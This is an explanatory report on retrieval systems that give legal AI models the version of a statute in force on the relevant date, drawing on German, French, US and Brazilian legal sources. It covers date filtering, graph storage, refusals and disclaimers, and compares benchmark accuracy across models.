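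## The case for a reference corpus that keeps every version of the law

With a versioned corpus, the model doesn't have to infer which years a text covers, because whoever builds the corpus has already recorded the dates.

Supporters argue that an answer is correct only if it relies on the law in force on the applicable date. The system should therefore remove any text that was not in force then, however well its wording fits the question, before the model reads anything. Prior and colleagues want temporal validity to be a "hard constraint" on retrieval. Cymbler and colleagues count a nearly correct version as wrong. Their system answered 98% of a set of French tax questions correctly, compared with about 3% for models that had only the current code, though they chose questions that the current code could not answer.

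The corpus also keeps the old law available for disputes about earlier years, whereas retraining may erase it and web search tends to make it hard to find. The system can show the user which version it relied on, with its dates.

### Why similarity search can't separate versions

Most retrieval systems turn each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They do the same with the question and fetch the passages whose embeddings are closest to it. This works well when the passages are about different things, but successive versions of a tax article often differ by a single figure, so their embeddings are almost identical.

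The article number doesn't help find the right version of a law, because it stays the same across versions. A year in the question doesn't help either, because the text in force in 2021 may not contain the number 2021.

Simply adding old versions of the law to an ordinary corpus can make retrieval worse. If a system fetches the six closest passages, all six could be versions of article 81 in the French code, which has 94, and the system would miss the other rules needed for the answer. A corpus with only the current text avoids this problem, but it lacks the text needed to answer a question about 2018 if the rule has changed since.

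### Building the system

The first step is to collect the versions. Cymbler and colleagues retrieved the permanent identifier of every article from France's official legislation service, then each article's full history. Each version came with its text, start date, end date and a status such as "in force", "repealed" or "not yet in force". The data needed some cleaning because twenty entries had placeholder dates such as 22 February 2222, and some versions were "stillborn", meaning that another text replaced them before they took effect.

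The system extracts the applicable date from each question. Prior and colleagues do this with a text pattern that recognises dates. Fan and colleagues use a language model, which also converts references to time into a standard format.

The filter itself is simple. For an applicable date *t*, the system keeps a version *v* only if

$$\text{start}(v) \le t < \text{end}(v)$$

The start and end dates mark when the version is in force. A version still in force has no end date, so it only has to meet the first half of the condition.

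The system then searches the remaining texts for the right provision and passes it to the model with its dates.

One of the German test questions illustrates how the filter works. A landlord gives a tenant notice on 10 February 2025. The tenant objects by email on 20 February, and the landlord replies that an objection needs a handwritten signature. Section 574b of the German Civil Code required written form until the end of 2024, but since 1 January 2025 it has accepted "text form", which includes email.

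| Version of section 574b | Start | End | In force on 20 February 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written form required | before 2025 | 1 January 2025 | No |
| Text form is enough | 1 January 2025 | none | Yes |

The filter removes the first version, so the model receives only the second and should answer that the objection was valid. The model may still retain the old rule from training, but nothing in the retrieved text supports that rule.

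The two dates in this question fall under the same version of the law. If the landlord had given notice on 20 December 2024 and the tenant had objected in January, the dates would fall under different versions. The date of the tenant's objection determines which version applies, but a pattern that only finds dates can't identify which date to use.

Vague dates are also a problem. The German rule on police blood samples changed on 24 August 2017, so a question that says only "in 2017" could refer to either version. Fan and colleagues keep every version that was in force at any point during the time given in the question, so the model would get both texts and have to choose between them.

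The answer can be lost even at the last step, when the articles are passed to the model. Cymbler and colleagues first cut every article off at 6,000 characters, which removed the figure they needed from a handful of long articles. But the models did worse when they had to find one number in the full text of a very long article. The researchers therefore pass the model up to 8,000 characters of each article, made up of its opening and the passages closest to the question.

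### Finding the right provision

Prior and colleagues built two systems that differ only in how they search the filtered texts. In both, the model first names the statute that applies. RAG-kNN then uses similarity search to find the six passages closest to the question and loads the full paragraphs that contain them. RAG-ToC instead gives the model the statute's table of contents, and the model chooses which paragraphs to read, much as a lawyer might.

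The table of contents should help when a relevant rule doesn't resemble the question, such as a cap on damages in a case about a careless audit. Similarity search should do better when a heading doesn't indicate what the paragraph contains. On questions about recent amendments, the researchers found no significant difference between the two methods and concluded that the date filter matters more than the choice of method. But the table of contents also needs a date, because legislatures add and renumber provisions.

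Fan and colleagues run three searches on the filtered texts at once: one for exact keywords, one by embedding, and one with BM25, a standard method that ranks texts by the words they share with the question. They merge the three rankings by giving each text *d* the score

$$\text{score}(d) = \frac{3}{60 + r_{\text{keyword}}} + \frac{2}{60 + r_{\text{embedding}}} + \frac{1}{60 + r_{\text{BM25}}}$$

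where each *r* is the text's place in that ranking. Exact keywords therefore count as much as the other two searches together, which suits questions that name an article or use a legal term.

The French system works in the opposite order, finding the article before choosing the version. Its search index holds only the first, middle and last versions of each article, which is enough to recognise what the article is about. The system picks the five best articles, then loads the version of each that was in force on the applicable date. An article with many versions therefore can't crowd out the others. The few remaining failures came mostly from missing the article, not from choosing the wrong version.

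### Ranking by date instead of filtering

A strict filter depends on correct dates. If the system extracts the wrong date, or the corpus has the wrong end date for a version, the filter discards the right text and no later step can bring it back. Nam, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *TimelyRAG*, therefore use the date to rank texts instead of excluding them. Each text gets the score

$$\text{Score} = (1-\alpha)\,S + \alpha\,T$$

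where *S* measures how similar the text is to the question, *T* measures how well its dates fit, and α sets the balance between them. The main part of *T* is a distance in time. It is zero if the date in the question falls within the in-force period, and otherwise it is the gap to the nearest end of that period. The system scales the distances so that the candidate with the best fit gets *z* = 0 and the one with the worst fit gets *z* = 1, and then calculates *T* = e^(−γz), where γ sets the size of the penalty.

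A rule that expired recently gets almost no penalty. In the tenancy case, the written-form rule ended 50 days before the tenant's email. If the most distant candidate is ten years away, *z* is about 0.014. With γ = 1 and the formula's auxiliary terms left out, the old rule gets a *T* of 0.986 and the correct rule gets 1. A slightly closer match in wording could then put the old rule first. A larger γ would widen the gap but also make the method behave more like a filter.

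Nam and colleagues report gains of up to 28.6% on a standard ranking measure. Their test uses synthetic documents and 12,000 Korean questions written by a language model, so real statutes may be harder. The method seems best suited to collections with unreliable dates, such as company policies. For statutes with official dates, a strict filter makes more sense.

### Passages that make sense on their own

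Someone also has to split the statutes into passages, and a passage can lose its meaning out of context. *What Is the Law?* (Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, 2025) describes a Stanford system that addresses this problem, the Statutory Research Assistant (STARA). It is meant to find every provision on a subject, such as every federal crime.

STARA first splits a code into its smallest numbered units. It then combines or divides them to get passages of about 1,000 words, because the researchers found that passages under 100 words lacked context and those over 2,000 were too complex for the model. It adds up to four things to each passage:

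- the headings above it,
- the definitions of its terms,
- the opening words of any list it belongs to,
- later text that qualifies it.

A keyword filter then produces a shortlist, and a language model checks each passage on it against the user's description.

One passage in the US Code refers to "efficiencies or cost savings" from moving staff to "the Corporation". STARA adds the definition of "the Corporation", which is a federal development finance agency. It also adds the opening words of the list the passage belongs to, which require the President to send Congress a plan within 120 days of 5 October 2018. Without those words, a reader could not tell from the passage that the deadline passed years ago.

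STARA surveys a code as published and doesn't choose between versions, but a versioned corpus needs the same kind of preparation. Any material added to a passage also has to match that passage's date. If a definition changed in 2020, a passage from 2018 needs the old definition.

According to Stanford RegLab's *Frequently Asked Questions*, STARA covers the US Code, federal regulations, the codes of all 50 states and San Francisco's municipal code. Developers can add another legal code if it has well-structured markup.

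### Storing the law as a graph

A more ambitious design stores the law as a graph, a network of linked records. In *Graph RAG for Legal Norms* (2025), de Martim, who works at Brazil's Federal Senate, describes one called SAT-Graph RAG (SAT is short for "structure-aware temporal"). It keeps a provision separate from its wording. For example, the opening of article 6 of the Brazilian Constitution, which lists social rights, has one permanent record linked to four dated versions of the text.

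Each amendment also has its own record, called an action. Constitutional Amendment 26 of February 2000 added housing to the list of rights. Its action links to the version the amendment ended, the version it created and the clause that ordered the change. The amendment is dated 14 February but took effect on publication the next day. The new version's identifier uses the earlier date, so a filter that relied on the identifier would apply the new version one day too early.

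When an article changes, the chapter and title that contain it also get new versions, which link to the existing records for everything that stayed the same. The graph therefore doesn't need another full copy of the constitution after each amendment. To rebuild the text for a given day, the system takes the latest version of each part up to that day.

De Martim (2025), in *Deterministic Legal Agents*, adds a fixed set of operations through which a language model can consult the graph. One example asks for the opening of article 6 as it stood on 20 May 2001:

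1. A search matches "article 6 of the Brazilian Constitution" to candidate records and gives each a confidence score.
2. The model chooses a record, and an operation fetches the version valid on 20 May 2001.
3. Another operation fetches that version's text, which includes housing.

The model can still make mistakes when it plans the steps, picks the record or writes the answer. But looking up the same record and date always returns the same version, and a log records every step, so a reviewer can see where an error happened.

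The lookup accepts a second date and uses the law as it stood on that day. For example, a lookup of the US standard deduction for 2025 would return $15,000 if the second date were in March 2025, but $15,750 if it were today. Each version can also have separate periods for when it is formally valid and when it applies, so the system can record an act that becomes law in February but applies only from May.

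If the model leaves out the first date, the lookup uses today's, which would bring recency bias back without warning. The design is a specification, and de Martim reports no accuracy tests. It takes more work to build than the French system, which needs only dated versions, but the extra work is worthwhile for questions about the amendments themselves, such as which provisions an act changed.

### Four ways to apply the wrong version

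Cymbler and colleagues name four failures. Their test covers only the first, because every question is about a single date in the past or present. The examples below use French tax changes from earlier sections.

| Failure | Example | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Current law substituted | Giving 25% for an accounting year that opened in 2018 | Keeping old versions and filtering by date |
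| Future law applied early | Using the withholding tables of 1 May 2026 for wages paid in March | Recording when each version starts to apply |
| Wrong amendment chosen | Returning today's text when asked for article 219 "before the act of July 2019" | Recording which act produced each version |
| Versions merged | Giving one rate when asked to compare 2021 with 2022 | Running the filter once for each date |

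A simple date filter handles the first two questions. The third is harder because it names an act but no date, so the system has to look up when the act took effect or follow a link such as SAT-Graph's actions. Cymbler and colleagues note that this kind of question is common in case law, where courts often apply an older text to older facts. For the fourth, the system has to recognise that the user wants two answers.

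### Questions that a date filter can't settle

Many people ask legal questions without giving a date, in which case De Martim's lookup uses today's date. Nam and colleagues use the date the question was asked and say that wording should count for more when the question doesn't mention a date. As printed, however, their formula still sets α, the weight on dates, to at least one half in that case, unless the term for date precision can be negative. Assuming today's date is sensible for a waiter who wants to know about tax on tips, but not for someone who has just received a letter about their 2022 tax return. A better system could check whether the rule has changed in recent years and ask for the date only if it has.

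A retroactive law covers a period before it was adopted. Fan and colleagues start from the premise that applying statutes retroactively violates core legal principles. This is a good default for criminal law, but legislatures openly pass retroactive tax laws, as France did when it raised the 2025 income threshold in February 2026. A corpus can handle this if it records a new version's start date as the first day the version covers, rather than the day it became law. Criminal law also has an exception to the default. Under section 2 of the German Criminal Code, if the law changes between the offence and the judgment, the court applies the mildest version. A filter set to the date of the offence would exclude a milder law that came later.

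Transitional provisions keep an old rule in force for some people after a new one takes effect. Nam and colleagues give the example of a university where students who enrolled before 2021 follow the old graduation rules. Two students who ask the same question on the same day can therefore need different versions of the rules. The system needs each student's enrollment date to choose the right version, and the question may not include it.

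Sometimes the old rule stays in the current text. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested STARA on the unemployment insurance laws of US states. Its accuracy was 83%, or 92% after they corrected errors in the official answers. Michigan's code still contains a formula for benefit years that began before October 2000, and STARA presented it as the state's current method. It also counted an Indiana method for claims filed before July 2012, though its answer described it as historical. The questions didn't specify whether expired rules should count, and the researchers trace many of STARA's 44 reasoning errors to that omission. A filter set to today's date wouldn't remove either rule, because both sections are still in force. The system has to read the date limit in the text, or someone has to record it separately, as de Martim's second period allows.

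An answer can also depend on several rules that changed at different times. In another of the German questions, an auditor negligently approves false accounts in March 2020 and the company loses €1.2 million. The answer draws on four sections of the Commercial Code. One of them capped the auditor's liability at €1 million at the time, so the company can recover only that much. The cap for such companies is now €1.5 million, so under today's text it could recover the full loss. The filter works here because one date governs all four sections. The system would need a separate date for each rule if the rules depended on different dates, for instance if the tax year determined the rate but the day of filing determined the penalty.

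Court rulings can change what a provision means without changing its text, so a date filter returns the same text for dates before and after the ruling. De Martim's design allows an interpretive version alongside the statutory one, but the model has to select which one the answer should follow. Fan and colleagues use web search to find judicial interpretations, which brings back the problem of undated pages.

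Linking judgments to the right version of a statute is also difficult. Cymbler and colleagues released 69,208 links between French tax judgments and articles, using the version of each article in force on the day of the decision. But a court that decides a case in 2023 about a 2018 tax bill will normally apply the 2018 text. They audited a sample of the links and found 98% to 99% correct, but they checked whether the court had cited that article of the tax codes, not whether it had applied the linked version.

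Besides indexed tax figures, a corpus that holds only statutes lacks rules set in regulations or policy documents. In the American test, STARA searched only statutes, so it missed rules on part-time work that Utah, Oregon and Nevada had set in those other sources. Adding regulations and guidance to the corpus with their own dates would fix this, although they may be harder to date than statutes.

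### Where dated law comes from

France makes this approach unusually easy. Its official service, Légifrance, gives software free access and returns an article's complete history in one request. Cymbler and colleagues list official services in Switzerland, Belgium, Luxembourg and Germany as similar sources.

Prior and colleagues disagree about Germany, reporting that it has no public, legally authoritative database of past consolidated statutes that software can read. They therefore used Buzer, a privately run website with unofficial texts. Their account is more convincing because they had to find the data to build their system. Brazil publishes compilations of a law for each date on which it changed, but de Martim notes that these are unofficial too.

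In the United States, the House of Representatives publishes the US Code in XML, a format that marks the structure of a text for software. Surani and colleagues used these files for STARA. A new edition of the code appears every six years, with updates in between. Each edition shows the law at one point in time but doesn't give every section a start and end date, as Légifrance does. To find these dates, a developer would have to compare versions and then check the amending acts, because a change may start to apply before or after it enters the code. Past versions of federal regulations are easier to find because the government's online edition lets readers choose a date as far back as 2017.

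The UK's National Archives runs a legislation website that shows many acts as they stood on a chosen date, though usually not before 1991. The site also warns readers about amendments that its editors have not yet added. The European Union's EUR-Lex site provides dated consolidated versions of EU laws, but these have no legal force, and if one contains a mistake, the acts in the EU's Official Journal prevail.

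## The case for dated answers, refusals and human advisers

The editors of the UK legislation site warn readers when they have not yet added an amendment. Supporters of a fourth approach want AI systems to give similar warnings, because any system will sometimes lag behind the law, no matter how its developer updates it. They think a system should show when its source was last checked, decline to answer when it can't establish the current rule, and refer questions to a qualified person when a mistake could have serious consequences.

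A dated statement also stays true when the law changes. "The 2025 standard deduction for a single filer is $15,000" was correct only until July 2025. "As of 1 March 2025, the law set the deduction at $15,000" is still correct, and anyone who reads it a year later can see that it needs checking. Developers can easily add dates and refusals to any of the other three approaches.

### When to decline

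The simplest test is whether the applicable date is later than the system's training cutoff or last corpus update. If it is, the system may lack the rule that applies, so it should search or decline to answer.

This test misses retroactive changes. Suppose a developer last updated a corpus on 30 June 2025, and a single filer asks in August about the deduction for 2025. The tax year began before the update, so the question passes the test and the system answers $15,000, although Congress raised the amount in July. The system also has to compare the date of the last update with the date of the question, and check again or decline to answer if the gap is too long.

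How long is too long depends on how often the rule changes. *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2026) describes FreshCache, a method for deciding whether a system can reuse web evidence it has already fetched. FreshCache estimates the probability that the evidence is out of date, partly from how quickly the subject changes, and reuses it only if the risk is within a set limit. A simpler calculation assumes that a rule changes at random, λ times a year on average. The probability of at least one change in the *t* years since the last check is then

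$$P = 1 - e^{-\lambda t}$$

If a rule changes once a year on average, at random times, the chance that it has changed since the last check reaches 8% after 30 days. To limit that chance to 5%, the system would have to check again after about 19 days. But tax changes don't come at random, because many arrive with the annual budget. A French tax assistant would need more frequent checks while Parliament is finishing a finance act.

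If a system's sources conflict and it can't tell which one applies, it can also show both or decline to answer. For instance, the French tax authority's notices from 2018 and 2020 give different 2021 rates for large companies. The developer should not leave the handling of such conflicts entirely to the model, because *StaleBench* (2026), a test of outdated retrieval, cites earlier studies in which models resolved conflicting evidence unreliably. This approach also doesn't help if the corpus holds only the 2018 notice, because the system then has no conflict to detect.

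### Whether models know where their knowledge ends

Another option is to let the model decline to answer when it isn't confident. That works only if the model can identify the limits of its knowledge, but in tests by Pęzik and colleagues, models often misstated their cutoffs by months or years.

*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared what models claimed to know with what they knew, one fact at a time. It used 2,226 facts about the United States from 1999 to 2026, such as monthly inflation, share prices and interest rate decisions. A model first had to pick the correct value from a short list. A separate prompt listed each value twice, once with a claim to know it and once with an admission of guessing, and the model chose again. The researchers measured accuracy on the 1,340 facts that a model could not get right by repeating the previous month's value.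 Guessing would get about 27% of these right.

| Model | Correct | Claimed to know | Correct when it claimed not to know | Claimed not to know, after its knowledge ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 61% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 48% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 34% | 97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 48% | 29% | 78% |

GPT-5 reported not knowing any of the facts from after its knowledge cutoff, which is how a tax assistant should respond. But it also reported not knowing 46% of the earlier facts, and it got three quarters of those right. A system that declined to answer whenever GPT-5 reported not knowing would refuse many questions it could answer.

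Llama's errors are more dangerous. Its accuracy on share prices fell to chance for dates after mid-2021, but its responses still indicated knowledge of prices up to early 2023, and its developer gives a cutoff of December 2023. A date test based on that cutoff would therefore allow questions about two and a half years of prices for which the model's answers were no better than chance. It may be more accurate on other subjects from that period, since exact share prices are hard to memorize.

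All four models date from 2024 or 2025. They had to choose an option, so the study measures claims of knowledge, not refusals. Refusal rates past the cutoff varied widely among the models Pęzik and colleagues tested. *TiEBe* (2025), a test on notable world events, found that most models refused far more often for 2023 to 2025 than for earlier periods. One model, Sabiá-3, also refused unusually often on events from before its reported cutoff.

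Instructions can change what a model reports about its knowledge without changing the knowledge. When Qian and colleagues told GPT-5 to answer as if on a past date, the share of answers claiming prior knowledge fell from 39% to 1%, but accuracy barely changed. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a model that denied knowing about any event from November 2023 onward, yet produced details of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi on 15 November once its instructions mentioned a November 2023 cutoff. A developer who wants reliable refusals should therefore run the date test in ordinary software outside the model.

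A more basic weakness for law is that confidence can help catch invented answers but is a poor guide to outdated ones. The facts in this study, such as June 2023 inflation as first published, will never change. But a tax rule can change after a model has learned it, and the model will be just as confident in the old figure as before.

### An answer with its dates

Suppose a single filer asks on 1 March 2026 for the standard deduction for 2025. A dated answer might read:

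> The standard deduction for a single filer is $15,750 for tax year 2025 and $16,100 for 2026. An act of 4 July 2025 raised the 2025 amount from $15,000, effective from the start of that year. Source: IRS, Revenue Procedure 2025-32, version of 17 October 2025. Last checked: 1 March 2026.

The in-force period helps a reader who is actually filling in a return for another year. The sentence about the July act explains why an older IRS page, or an adviser's letter from that spring, gives $15,000. The date of the last check shows how much time has passed in which the law could have changed. If that date were 30 June 2025, the system should say that it can't confirm the amount and should link to the IRS's current page.

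These dates can be hard to get right. *Navigating the Shift* (2026), a comparison of Google with AI search, estimates the age of web pages from dates in their code and visible text. It uses the publication date if there is one, otherwise the date of the last change, and marks a page undated if it finds neither. Under that rule, the October 2024 IRS announcement would keep its 2024 date, although the agency has since added a warning.

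A "last checked" date can also mislead if the system read an old copy. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) tested whether AI search services answer from stored copies of web pages. Among answers about 90 public pages, it classed 20 from Anthropic's service as stale, compared with 3 misses in the control answers. The classification is rough and catches only about half of stale answers. A service that answers from stored copies could put today's date on a page it copied weeks ago, so it should show the date of the copy instead.

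### Whether warnings change what people do

Many chatbots show a general warning instead of a date. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested one such warning on 186 medical students. Each student diagnosed three ambiguous cases, then read feedback attributed to ChatGPT supporting the other diagnosis. Half the students also saw the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Students changed their diagnosis in 15.9% of cases with the warning and 15.3% without it.

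The title slightly overstates this result. The students rarely followed ChatGPT even without a warning, so a warning could not reduce their reliance by much. The trial was also too small to rule out a sizeable effect in either direction.

The best evidence for disclaimers comes from *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024). In the study, 400 people answered two logic questions from the American law school admission test and counted the contents of jars in two photographs. They answered alone first, then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o that was right or wrong at random. For one group, the advice ended with a reminder to verify it.

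On the logic questions, people who saw the reminder followed good advice 71% of the time, compared with 66% without it. They rejected bad advice 56% of the time, compared with 44%. The researchers combine the two results by dividing the rate of following good advice by the rate of following bad advice:

$$\frac{0.71}{1-0.56} \approx 1.6 \qquad \frac{0.66}{1-0.44} \approx 1.2$$

The difference was statistically significant, but the reminder brought no clear improvement on the jars. Bo and colleagues also expect people to stop noticing a warning that appears on every answer. They had asked participants not to consult outside sources, so the reminder made people more careful without leading them to check anything. A careful reader can find a flaw in a logical argument but can't tell whether $15,000 or $15,750 is correct without looking it up.

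Stronger wording can lower trust without changing decisions. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot set up to take their side. A banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong reduced their trust in it, but they remained about as convinced that they were right and were no more willing to make amends. Flattery may be harder to resist than a wrong tax figure, and the researchers leave open whether warnings about factual mistakes have the same problem.

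*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) tested the disclaimer "not financial advice" and found no significant effect from where it appeared. The study had only 52 participants, and its measure is doubtful because people who saw no disclaimer still rated the disclaimer's influence on them at 3.12 out of 5.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews such studies and concludes that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail look more promising, as do links to sources, which make checking easier. This favours a dated answer with a link over a general warning, although none of the four experiments above tested a dated label.

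Checking doesn't always help, however. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) recorded 30 cases in which people checked sources. In 4 of them, the final answer still matched ChatGPT's wrong answer. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool, but some still relied too much on the chatbot.

Providers have a reasonable case for keeping disclaimers. No system is free of errors, and a warning is easy to add and covers every answer. It may also limit a company's liability, though Blanchard and colleagues doubt that it does so by much. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) presents a May 2025 survey of 1,503 American adults by Google and the Ad Council Research Institute. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they checked AI output at least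 sometimes. Respondents disliked vague statements that AI makes mistakes but liked direct advice to verify results, and some wanted to know how. Kelley and colleagues recommend saying clearly that AI can be wrong, though not at every answer, and telling people what to do about it.

These are people's own accounts of what they do, and some said they check only when a result looks suspicious. An outdated tax figure usually doesn't look suspicious, so a useful instruction would name the page to check and the year to look for.

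### Referring people to a human

Whether a question should go to a human adviser depends on how much is at stake. If the system is wrong with probability *p* and the adviser with probability *q*, and a wrong answer costs *L*, the adviser is worth a fee of up to

$$(p - q)L$$

If the system is wrong 5% of the time and the adviser 1%, the adviser is worth up to $2,000 when $50,000 is at stake. The adviser is worth less than $7 when the stake is the $165 that a single filer would lose by using the old 2025 deduction.

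Models don't seem to refer people this selectively. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) examined 35,055 answers about mental health treatment from 41 models and found that 85% recommended consulting a professional. The share was 95% when the question came from a patient or caregiver. This may suit mental health, but a tax assistant that gave the same advice in nearly every answer would not help users tell which questions are worth paying a professional to answer.

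The formula also depends on the adviser's error rate, and human advisers can be wrong often. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, published two relevant audits in June 2026. For TIGTA's *Limited Testing Showed That Taxpayer Assistance Centers Did Not Always Provide Accurate Guidance* (2026), auditors posing as taxpayers made 91 unannounced visits to 82 IRS offices during the 2025 filing season. They received full assistance on 61 visits, and the answer was wrong on 28 of those, or 46%. On each visit they asked one of three questions:

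| Question | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| My spouse's refund last year went towards an old tax debt. Can I get my share of any refund on our joint return? | 20 |
| I bought a home last year but had to sell it to move for work. Do I owe tax on the sale? | 4 |
| Can I claim a credit for my dependent's college tuition? | 4 |

On another 19 visits, staff such as front-desk greeters gave an incomplete or inaccurate answer in a brief exchange. Including those, auditors left without a complete and correct answer on 47 of the 80 visits where IRS employees responded to their question. On 11 other visits, a guard turned them away or the office was unexpectedly closed. TIGTA chose offices near its available auditors, so the error rate may not hold for all IRS offices.

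Telephone staff did much better. TIGTA's *Taxpayers Continue to Experience Customer Service Issues When Calling Certain IRS Telephone Lines* (2026) reviewed 200 recorded calls on five lines from February to May 2025 and found inaccurate information in 14 (7%). It rated 52 calls (26%) as poor service overall, mostly because of dropped calls, failed transfers and long holds. The two error rates aren't directly comparable because the callers were real taxpayers and these lines mainly handle matters such as unpaid balances and identity theft.

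Both audits measured wrong answers in general, not outdated ones specifically. Neither tested an AI system on the same questions. The staff were government employees offering free help, so a paid tax adviser might do better or worse.

The office visits suggest one cause of error that people share with AI systems. IRS office staff must answer tax law questions using a reference tool that takes them through the taxpayer's circumstances step by step, but TIGTA found that they did not always use it. Models make a similar mistake when they answer from learned knowledge instead of searching. In December 2025 the IRS updated its appointment software to remind staff to use the tool.

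## Which approach finds the rule that applied on the date

Date-filtered retrieval, which removes every text that was not in force on the applicable date, did best in each study that compared it with another approach on changed law. Its lead varied widely, and some studies chose questions on which the other approaches were bound to fail. None of the studies tested all four approaches.

### German cases with a date in the facts

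Prior and colleagues come closest to a full comparison, because they put the same questions to models alone, with web search and with a versioned corpus. Their 312 questions on German law are of three kinds:

- 115 depend on an amendment that took effect after 1 November 2024, which they set as the training cutoff.
- 113 describe older events and depend on the earlier version of one provision.
- 84 describe older events and depend on several provisions, at least one of them in an earlier version.

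Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview wrote the questions. A program picked a provision at random from one of six statutes, such as the Civil Code or the Income Tax Act, and paired two successive versions of it. Gemini checked that the amendment had changed something substantive, such as a deadline or an amount, and wrote a short case and a gold answer. For the third kind of question, it drafted a case under current law and then moved the case to a date when at least one of the rules was different.

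Two senior law students and a qualified lawyer reviewed 697 questions and rejected 385, more than half. In some of the rejected questions, the amendment had changed only the wording, or the outcome was the same under both versions of the law. In others, the gold answer contained legal errors. The review made the test more reliable, but it also left only questions whose answer depends on which version of the law applies.

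The researchers ran each question in four settings. In the first, the model had no outside sources. In the second, it had web search, which ChatGPT and Claude could use or skip. DeepSeek has no search tool, so the researchers gave it extracts from Google results. The last two settings, RAG-ToC and RAG-kNN, filtered the statutes by date and then searched them by table of contents and by similarity, respectively. Another Gemini model graded the answers, and its scores agreed closely with a legal expert's on a sample.

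The table shows how often two models got full marks on the 115 questions about recent amendments.

| Model and setting | Outcome | Reasoning | Version of the law | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1 alone | 40% | 0% | 14% | 0 |
| ChatGPT-5.1, web search | 47% | 3% | 17% | 0 |
| ChatGPT-5.1, RAG-ToC | 83% | 46% | 73% | 2 |
| ChatGPT-5.1, RAG-kNN | 83% | 50% | 75% | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 alone | 24% | 0% | 5% | 22 |
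| Claude Sonnet 3.7, web search | 63% | 17% | 56% | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, RAG-ToC | 83% | 50% | 71% | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, RAG-kNN | 87% | 51% | 70% | 0 |

ChatGPT-5.1's 40% is worse than it looks, because many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer and guessing would get about half of those right. A model that correctly applies the old rule will usually get the outcome wrong. In the tenancy case, for example, it would classify the tenant's emailed objection of February 2025 as invalid, because the law required written form until the end of 2024. Another model might answer "valid" by luck or through a mistaken argument, which would explain how ChatGPT-5.1 got 46 outcomes right without ever getting full marks for its reasoning.

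Web search helped the older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, far more than it helped ChatGPT-5.1. With search, Claude Sonnet 3.7 applied the right version of the law in 56% of its answers, compared with 17% for ChatGPT-5.1. A buyer therefore can't assume that a system with web search will find new law.

Dated retrieval raised both models' accuracy on outcomes above 80%, but only about half of their answers got full marks for reasoning. Someone who needs a yes or no would usually get the correct one, but a lawyer would have to check the argument before copying it into a letter.

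The refusals are harder to interpret. Prior and colleagues told the models to answer only from the legal texts provided and to reply with a fixed sentence if these were insufficient. The first setting included no texts, so a model that followed the instruction strictly would have refused every question. Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused 22 questions and ChatGPT-5.1 refused none.

### German cases under older law

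The researchers used newer models for the questions about older events, because the difficulty is applying a superseded rule when the model also knows the current one. The figures are again the share of answers with a fully correct outcome.

| Model | Provisions | Alone | Web search | RAG-ToC | RAG-kNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.2 | one | 50% | 47% | 73% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | several | 43% | 39% | 62% | 57% |
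| Claude Opus 4.5 | one | 35% | 64% | 81% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | several | 26% | 64% | 79% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | one | 37% | 40% | 44% | 50% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | several | 27% | 30% | 45% | 39% |

ChatGPT-5.2 did slightly worse with web search than without it. DeepSeek gained much less from dated retrieval than the other two. Both retrieval systems rely on the model to name the applicable statute before the search begins, so a wrong choice leads to the wrong law even if the date is right. This may explain part of DeepSeek's result.

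Refusals account for most of the gap between ChatGPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 under dated retrieval. On the 84 questions with several provisions, ChatGPT-5.2 with RAG-kNN got 48 outcomes right and refused 20 times. So it was right on 75% of the questions it answered, about the same as Claude, which refused none. A refusal does less harm than an outdated answer, but neither earns any credit in a score that counts only correct outcomes.

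With web search, only two of the 821 answers across all three kinds of question were refusals, both from DeepSeek. Without sources, Claude Opus 4.5 refused 36 of the 197 questions about older events. Once a model finds a page on the subject, it seems to treat that page as sufficient, although every model using search got the outcome wrong in more than a third of these cases.

The age of the case also mattered most when the models searched the web. The researchers split the questions about older events at 30 October 2014, the midpoint of the events' date range. With web search, outcome scores were 0.20 to 0.24 higher (on a scale from 0 to 1) for the newer cases, and the difference was statistically significant only in that setting. Search engines may favour new pages, or the web may hold fewer pages that describe the law of 2008. Better ranking would help only with the first problem.

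The cause of the gains remains uncertain. The retrieval systems had a date filter, but they also searched a clean collection of statutes instead of the open web, and either could have raised the scores. To separate the two effects, Prior and colleagues removed the filter for a subset of the questions. They describe the drop in accuracy as "substantial" but give no figure.

### French tax figures

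Cymbler and colleagues isolate the effect of the version much better. Their test, FiscalQA Pro, has 209 scored questions about figures in 33 articles of the French tax code, such as an allowance or a tariff in a given year. The researchers wrote the questions after a program had searched the tax code's history for numbers that changed, and a French tax professional reviewed the questions. An answer is correct only if it contains both the right article number and the exact figure for the date. Ordinary software checks this without an AI grader.

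Eleven models answered every question under four conditions.

| What the model received | Average correct | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 3.0% | 0–12.0% |
| The right article in its current version | 2.7% | 0.5–10.5% |
| Five articles found by the system, each in the version for the date | 98.3% | 95.2–99.5% |
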